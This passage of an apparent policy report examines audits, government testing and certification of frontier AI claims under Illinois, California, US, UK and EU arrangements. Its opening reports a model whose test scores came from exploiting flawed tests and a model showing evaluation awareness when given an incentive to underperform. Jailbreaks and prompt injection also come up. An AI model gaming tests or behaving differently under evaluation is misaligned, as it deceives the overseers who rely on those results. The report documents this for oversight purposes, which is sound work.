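The guidance also gives two examples of why assessors need more than a model's final answers. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. The evaluation organization Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its answers alone gave assessors no reason for caution, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in runs without the incentive.

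OpenAI has also used a method closer to auditing. When it was impractical for outsiders to run a test, OpenAI had them review its methods and evidence, then addressed the gaps they found.

OpenAI wrote this guidance for the people who assess it, but most of the recommendations would make the company's own claims easier to challenge. The main limitation, which OpenAI states in a footnote, is that the guidance doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment or for a model's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities and safeguards. It is therefore more useful for assessing claims about jailbreaks than for assessing a claim that a model will keep behaving honestly when nobody attacks it.

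### What Illinois requires

Earlier laws on frontier AI relied mostly on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026.

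The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by capability, which they consider more directly related to risk. A developer that reached the frontier with less computing power would need an audit under their definition but not under the Illinois law.

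From January 1, 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

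The audit is essentially a compulsory review of whether a developer complies with the section of the Act that requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The Act lists the topics the framework must address, including how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures, but does not say how strict the framework must be. An auditor could therefore find that a developer broke its own rule on updates, but not that the rule was too lax.

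Most behavioral stability claims fall outside the audit. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. An agent that leaks one customer's emails after a prompt injection falls far below that threshold. But the same section of the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The auditor must assess compliance with the whole section, so the audit seems to cover a false claim that safeguards reliably block requests for bioweapons help.

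Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so the legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some.

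A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that gives a false pass, but the lead auditor must sign the report. This requirement has improved results in financial auditing, according to research that Brundage and colleagues cite. Liability under other laws remains.

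### What California enacted

California took a different approach with two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Its governor signed both on September 9, 2026.

The first, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the criteria, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which states that no developer has to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit. A verifier may charge the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. (Whether that is enough to keep assessors honest is a separate dispute.)

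If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law also treats an audit under a standard identified through that law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could present a favorable audit as evidence that it took care, but the injured person could still win. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for audits without making them immune from liability.

An earlier version of the bill expected much more of verifiers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June 16 text, the state would have considered whether a verifier could confirm that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. "Will maintain" is a persistence claim, which an assessor could validate but not verify. The same draft worded its proposed safety standards more carefully. They would have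 examined whether a system "has achieved and maintained" such a level, which an assessor could check against records.

The enacted law contains neither phrase. Its test is instead whether a verifier can assess the risks a system poses and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment. The final text also omits the draft's seven-member standards commission and its "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. The new wording is closer to what auditors can do, but it is less useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the system will still be safe after the next update.

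The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

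The legislature loosened AB 1405's limits on auditors changing jobs before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Brundage and colleagues had recommended cooling-off periods in both directions.

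| Law | Who must have an audit | Who may do it | What the public sees | What a bad auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | No penalty under the Act |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors that the state designates as experts in AI risk | The state's criteria for designation | Suspension or loss of designation |
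| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, with partly separate rules for licensed accountants | The auditor's registration details; the audit report goes to the audited company | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would require large frontier developers to hire verifiers that the federal government licenses and oversees. The draft would provide both the compulsory audits that California lacks and the supervision of auditors that Illinois lacks. Virginia has passed a law that tells state officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

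### Whether enough auditors exist

The most practical objection to the Illinois law is that it requires an audit from a profession that barely exists. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint about AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on the bill, the Chamber's representative called a registry "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. The complaint is stronger against the Illinois law, which makes audits compulsory and starts them a year before California's registration requirement. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards come from other fields. Brundage and colleagues themselves wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

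At the California hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. The analogy is weak because accountants have settled rules about what a correct statement looks like. A better reply is that Illinois requires much less than a full frontier audit. Outsiders already check whether companies follow written rules in banking, nuclear power and aviation, and an accounting firm could do the same for an AI developer if it hired model specialists as subcontractors, which the Act allows. The firms have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal requirement gives them a reason to invest.

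This reply is convincing on whether a developer followed its own procedures, but less so on the model's behavior, where the supply of specialists matters most. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 audits are achievable now, but the group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could expect more work if audits became routine. The group also warns that a small pool of auditors makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Illinois lets each developer choose its auditor from that pool.

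## The case for testing by government

Supporters of government testing object to letting a developer choose who examines its most dangerous systems. A public tester doesn't need the developer's business, its staff can hold security clearances, and a law can force the developer to give it access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. That is overstated, because the American and British governments already test some models before release, though only when the developer agrees.

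Some supporters want public bodies to run the tests themselves. Others would leave much of the testing to outside evaluators but let the state stop a release based on their findings.

### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out when governments do the auditing. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, annual reports, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and at government contractors. The comparison relies mainly on four criteria, which together determine how "critical" an audit is.

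| Criterion | How the study measured it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm to outsiders | Ratings in a national risk register | Disputed; catastrophic in some scenarios, fairly low in others |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the ISO standards and the share still in development | High |
| Sensitivity of the information an auditor needs | Government secrecy classifications | High if a test exposes routes to misuse; lower for tests through an API |
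| Cost of verification | How invasive the audit has to be | High for attacks that use a model's internals; lower for standard benchmarks |

Public bodies tend to do more of an audit themselves when the audit is more critical. In nuclear cybersecurity, public inspectors and the plant's own staff collect the evidence, and the public body judges it. Private parties do most of the work for radio devices, which are less dangerous, easier to check, and too numerous for a regulator to examine one by one. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a public body might be able to examine them all.

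Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing models for critical risks when the tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private assessors under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run standard tests that do not require access to the internals.

Private assessors would still test most behavioral stability claims. For example, a private laboratory could run the injection benchmark for Fable 5.1, because it doesn't require access to the weights. A claim that safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons is a better candidate for government testing, because a record of the attacks that got past the safeguards would itself be dangerous.

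The study is weaker evidence for government testing than it may appear, because it describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the risks of the industry, but they acknowledge that politics and history also shaped the choice of auditors.

### Amodei's comparison with aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the government should require technical tests of frontier models and be able to block or reverse their release. He models the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. He compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly.

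Amodei previously favored disclosure laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the worst dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, largely because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

The comparison with aviation doesn't settle who runs the tests. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) starts with private ones, because it would take time to build a government agency that could do the job. It works roughly like this:

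1. The rules cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
2. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
3. At least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer examines the models and safeguards. It can read the unredacted risk report and question the company.
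4. The evaluator publishes a review and states where it disagrees with the developer about the level of risk. Apart from confidential information, the developer generally can't restrict what it publishes.
5. A government agency reviews the results. If the developer skipped a required step, hired an unsuitable evaluator, gave it too little time or access, or deployed a model that the assessments found dangerous, the agency can seek a remedy. Remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models, and limits on models already in use.

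Anthropic recommends the first four steps but offers the fifth as a set of options, and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version. It also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers can't pick a lenient one.

An outside evaluator has to do more under the framework than under the Illinois audit, judging the danger as well as whether the company followed its own rules. The evaluator also considers the model as deployed, with its safeguards active, and so has to decide whether those safeguards will resist attack, which is a resistance claim about catastrophic misuse. Like the Illinois law, the framework would mostly not cover everyday prompt injection.

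To prevent arbitrary decisions, Anthropic suggests that the agency might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could then act on a danger only if the developer or the evaluator had reported it. If both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unsuitable or had lacked time or access. If the evaluator was competent and had enough time and access, the agency could not act, even if its own experts had recognized the danger.

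Aviation is also a poor guide to persistence claims. An aircraft design usually stays in service for years, far longer than a model like Fable 5.1. Anthropic would require a new system card only when a model becomes materially more capable in one of the four risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The developer would normally be the first to decide whether an update met either condition.

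Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The thresholds weaken that accusation by exempting small companies, but a developer that had just crossed them would find the costs harder to bear than Anthropic would.

### What American testers do

The main US tester is a Commerce Department unit that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the center test models before and after release. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, Anthropic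 and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and developers often give the center versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testing these versions is a good way to find out how dangerous a model's abilities are, but it provides little evidence about resistance claims, which usually depend on the safeguards.

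NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed. None of this gives a buyer an attestation. A vendor can truthfully say that the center tested its model without disclosing the results.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, added a second arrangement. It requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

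The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval before release. In an earlier draft, the administration had asked for 90 days of access, but it dropped that version after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

This arrangement doesn't produce an attestation either. "Covered frontier model" means that the NSA considers the model unusually good at hacking, though it may sound like an official endorsement. A hospital can't learn from the label whether the model will obey an instruction hidden in an email.

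The government has nevertheless shown that it can take a model off the market. On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) attributes the order to the discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026) reports that two weeks later the government let some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 was still suspended.

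The Miami Herald reported that officials wanted Anthropic to patch every jailbreak before release. Anthropic and independent security researchers replied that no guardrail can stop every possible prompt. They have a point, since no finite number of tests could confirm a failure rate of zero. With a published threshold, Anthropic would have known in advance what it had to achieve, and buyers would have known what Fable 5's eventual return meant.

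### What British and European testers do

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release with the developers' consent. Anthropic submits its systems to both the institute and the US center. The institute publishes some of its findings, which makes it more useful to buyers at present than the US center. But it isn't a regulator, it can't stop a release, and it doesn't certify models. Its findings apply to the version and setup tested, and they can disprove a claim more easily than support one. A single jailbreak disproves a claim that the safeguards always hold, but failing to find one shows only that the institute's experts didn't succeed in the time they had.

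The European Commission has stronger legal powers, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance or when it wants to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

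These powers let the Commission investigate models, but a model doesn't have to pass a Commission test before release. The Act doesn't provide for a certificate after an evaluation. If the Commission has taken no action against a model, it may not have investigated that model.

### Staff, politics and secrecy

Governments may not have enough people to do this work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country such as the US would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen on a single threat in the most demanding tests. They based this rough estimate on a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has grown considerably since. Most of the staff would need technical skills that AI companies pay well for, and public hiring is slow to adapt.

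The US is far from those numbers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls the center "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader. The US Tech Force, a separate federal program to recruit cyber talent, had brought in just 10 people by late May, five months after its launch.

A small center can borrow staff. The American center draws on experts from across government, which may help explain how it completed more than 40 evaluations, although that count doesn't measure how thorough they were. Stein and colleagues also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods. Anthropic proposes starting with private evaluators and building government capacity later. This reduces the problem less than it seems to, because both plans recruit from the same small group of specialists.

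Political pressure is a harder objection to answer. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had been informally reporting to a White House office at its request.

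Better coordination is a legitimate aim, and neither report shows that anyone altered a test result. But the White House also wants American companies to lead in AI. A tester that reports to it could face pressure to pass a favored company's model or find fault with another's, and a buyer would have no way to tell if that had happened.

Anthropic proposes several protections: the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, developers could appeal to a court quickly, and the agency might have to sue before imposing a penalty. These would help a developer that the government treated unfairly, but they would do much less for the public if the government went easy on a developer, because that developer would have no reason to appeal.

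The administration has also kept its testing rules secret. It finished the voluntary framework required by the June order around the August 1 deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking capabilities. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

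The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had handed over 132 pages, but called the disclosure "very partly" revealing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

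Secrecy can also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies have read the rules, while the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers.

Some secrecy is necessary because leaked questions would spoil the tests and leaked attacks would help attackers. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide what the tests measure, who decides, or how a developer can challenge a result. Jake Taylor, who established the US center and now runs an AI company, wants public, interpretable safety benchmarks (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026).

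The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. As a compromise, it proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Including them would add time and cost, but a second set of experts would take part in the secret process. To give buyers an attestation, the government would also have to publish the model version, the property tested and the result.

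## The case against certifying AI behavior now

Some people think that no certifier, auditor or government should sign statements about AI behavior yet. Civil liberties advocates worry that the tests are too unreliable and that a certificate would therefore create false confidence and protect the company that holds it. Business groups object that the auditors and standards don't exist. If lawmakers accept this argument, buyers will have to rely on developers' own statements for now, with lawsuits and lost reputation as the penalty for false ones.

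### Why a weak certificate could be worse than none

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties nonprofit, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026. In it, Miranda Bogen and her coauthors warn that a badly built system of assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Their companion explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, explains that despite a great deal of research, it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

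An unreliable test does more damage with a certificate attached. A "certified" badge based on Fable 5.1's benchmark score would leave out the stronger attacker's results and Anthropic's own warning, yet many buyers would trust it more than the system card. (Whether better tests could solve this is a dispute of its own.)

A certificate can also help the developer after something goes wrong, because California's SB 813 lets courts consider a qualifying audit. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the bill's sponsor, Fathom, describes companies volunteering for verification to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". If a system passes when it should have failed, the developer might use the certificate in court as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, against a customer who relied on it.

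Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT also warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. The group notes too that most industry proposals target catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties.

Despite these concerns, CDT thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but it sets demanding conditions. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommended that an assessment's scope match its goal, and that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

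*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) added that assessors need specific metrics and a mix of methods, since no method works alone. For example, a fixed benchmark gives a figure that others can reproduce, while open-ended attacks can expose weaknesses that the benchmark's designers never considered.

Someone also has to act on the findings. Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta before joining CDT, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. By her standard, the UK AI Security Institute's voluntary tests are not enough, however good they are, because the institute can't stop a release.

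### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for audits that make a product look safe without making it safer. Bogen argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which appears rigorous but ignores real risks. Her team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and the assessor's independence. Internal reviewers usually have the most access but are the least credible, while adversarial outsiders are more credible but have less access. A vendor can call either kind of work an "audit", so a buyer who hears only that word can't tell which was done.

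New York City's experience shows how little a poorly designed mandate can achieve. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about the law. The institute found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit, and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing ecosystem that made hiring fairer. CDT suggests that the law was too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

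This is a weaker example of audit washing than it may seem, because the researchers' count shows that few employers published audits, not that many unfair tools passed them. The count is good evidence that a mandate doesn't automatically create an auditing profession, but it is little evidence of whether certificates mislead their readers. On the other hand, bias in hiring is probably easier to audit than resistance to manipulation, because no attacker is adapting to defeat the hiring tool.

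Anyone making the measurement argument also has to compare certificates with what buyers have now, which is phrases like "most robust model to date". Those phrases can create false confidence too. The argument is weak against claims that an assessor can check from records, such as an identity claim. It is strongest against a certificate that promises resistance to attackers nobody has met yet.

CDT's worry would be much weaker if test results predicted what happened after release. Assessors could publish expected failure rates for several developers' models, then compare them with how often new attackers succeeded over the following months. A record of assessors refusing certificates, and of developers delaying or repairing products as a result, would answer the concern that assessment mainly protects companies.

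### What the business groups want first

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote a joint letter against AB 1405, the bill that created California's registry of AI auditors. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes their description of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". They complain that the field has no comprehensive standards for audit procedures, no robust rules for auditors' conduct, and too few resources for complex audits. Independence isn't enough, in their view. Auditors should be certified professionals working under a framework that does at least three things:

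1. It exposes auditors to legal and reputational consequences for misconduct or negligence.
2. It keeps auditors impartial and obliges them to protect trade secrets.
3. It sets clear standards by which companies, shareholders, the public and courts can decide whether to rely on a report.

These demands are reasonable. The Illinois audit law falls short on two of them because it borrows its auditing standards and doesn't penalize a false pass.

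However, the Chamber and TechNet also objected to SB 813, which was meant to fill some of the gaps described in the letter. The June draft would have had a seven-member commission write standards and set procedures for suspending bad auditors. The Chamber replied that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards organizations draw on thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advisory or effectively binding, and that binding standards might let the commission bypass the usual rulemaking safeguards.

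TechNet mainly objected to a state acting alone. It pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face several conflicting sets of "best practices."

The enacted law dropped the commission, which addressed the complaint about seven people but not TechNet's complaint about a patchwork. TechNet has been more receptive to action by Congress. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have the federal government license verifiers for the largest developers. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, responded that America "needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks". A single national scheme might therefore win over some opponents, but one limited to national security wouldn't cover most of the claims that ordinary buyers rely on.

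The largest developers have been more supportive than the trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law, and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. CDT's warning about moats is a reason not to treat their support as proof that the audits would work, since these companies can afford audits more easily than their smaller rivals.

### Whether standards have to come first

The California committee drew a different lesson from the trade groups' letter. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, which standards auditors must apply, and how to keep them independent, competent and accountable. This suggests that the lack of an auditing profession is a reason to create one.

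Waiting also makes the problem worse. In 2025 California passed SB 53, on frontier developers, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, without the independent audits that earlier drafts had required. Each time, potential auditors lost paid work that would have given them experience. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, much as the Chamber does, but treats this as a reason to make it a profession. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay about New York's frontier AI law, goes further and argues that the legal requirement should come before the standards.

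The EU adopted the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems before the standards for meeting them were ready, and delays in those standards then helped force it to postpone the rules. A mandate can prompt work on standards without ensuring that they are finished on time.

Others are working on standards first. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to the VET AI Act, a US bill that would have NIST write detailed specifications for outside evaluators. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has a new Centre for AI Measurement. The laboratory asked for evidence until October 9 to help decide which testing problems the center should address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The field is still choosing its first problems, so a standard for certifying resistance to prompt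 injection is some way off.

A middle course is to pilot a testing scheme and learn from it. Anthropic argued in 2024, before it favored binding rules, that nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate and that prototyping a testing regime would provide the evidence to find out. A pilot is useful only if its failures would be made public, so it should report disagreements between assessors as well as passes.

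The kind of statement an assessor signs also matters. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, cites a commenter who thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should be as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. Without agreed standards, the agency notes, an audit may have to weigh many factors, which makes it more important to disclose the scope and methods. A claim with a definite attacker, threshold and period makes part of the audit a yes-or-no question again, which an assessor can answer without a general theory of robustness. Somebody still has to decide whether the attacker and threshold are the right ones.

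The lack of standards is therefore a good argument against issuing broad certificates today, but a poor one against paying people to develop and test narrower ones. The trade groups' practical objections would be much weaker if two auditors could separately examine the same model and reach the same conclusion, at a reasonable cost and without leaking secrets.

### When developers would call in outsiders

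The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, makes a more moderate case for relying on developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

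The Forum describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own assessment by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can test the conclusion with different methods, such as their own attacks. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which is more a form of help than a check on the developer.

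Outsiders who rerun a test sometimes find errors in the original code, biased scoring, or results that change when the prompt is slightly altered. Reviewers who only read the methods can notice that a hacking exercise measures skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks, but they can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Rerunning everything is expensive, and the results may still differ because frontier models don't always give the same answer to the same input.

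The Forum considers outside assessment especially valuable when a model approaches or reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. For example, if a developer reports that its model is just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, outsiders could repeat the developer's tests of that skill. For a model far from any threshold, targeted confirmation may be enough.

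This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but, like the Illinois audit, it suits catastrophic risks better than the claims most buyers care about. A new classifier might justify an outside test, but the tenth routine adjustment to it might not, even if that adjustment breaks it. The developer also decides when outsiders look and how deeply. If it misjudges how close a model is to a threshold, it may never request the assessment that would have revealed the mistake.

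### What a false statement costs the developer

Relying on developers' own statements works only if false ones hurt the developer. Reputational damage does hurt to some extent, since a customer who suffers a breach may leave and a published jailbreak is embarrassing. But concern for reputation hasn't kept companies to their broader promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July report in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic ranked first in the report with only a C+. Weakening a promise is different from lying about a model, and the grades reflect the institute's own priorities, but the companies evidently expected to survive the criticism.

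Reputation also works poorly when nobody can settle whether a company broke its word. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had violated its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety rules. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the disagreement before a model shipped.

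Lawsuits and penalties could be a stronger deterrent. General consumer protection law forbids deceptive advertising, and Illinois also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Illinois law's maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for its audit rule. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalties would be much harsher, reaching $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). At that rate, a violation lasting ten weeks, as long as Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Fable model, could cost about $70 million.

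Even a large penalty applies only if somebody proves the statement false, and vague statements are hard to disprove. A customer whose agent obeyed a malicious email couldn't disprove "our least prompt injectable model yet" by pointing to the breach. A promise of fewer than 2% failures under stated conditions would be much easier to challenge. Liability may therefore encourage developers to make vaguer claims, when buyers need more specific ones. The developer also holds most of the evidence. A customer may not know which model answered a request, or whether a classifier changed the week before.

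Insurers often help liability work by inspecting risks and charging careless companies more. AIUC already sells insurance for AI agents, but catastrophic risks are harder to price. A Fortune (2026) commentary in favor of the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating these risks. If so, liability needs outside assessment to work well and can't simply replace it.

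The business groups' position would be more convincing if courts and regulators regularly penalized developers for specific false claims about how their models behave, and if developers responded by making their claims more accurate rather than vaguer. It would be less convincing if customers kept suffering serious failures and losing their cases because only the developer had the records.

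## Whether tests can show that a model resists manipulation

Suppose an assessor makes 5,000 attempts to manipulate a model and the model resists all of them. The calculation applied earlier to KPMG's 900 tests gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 600 times in a million similar sessions, yet it would have a 5% chance of resisting all 5,000 attempts. A model that failed once in 10,000 sessions would have a 61% chance.

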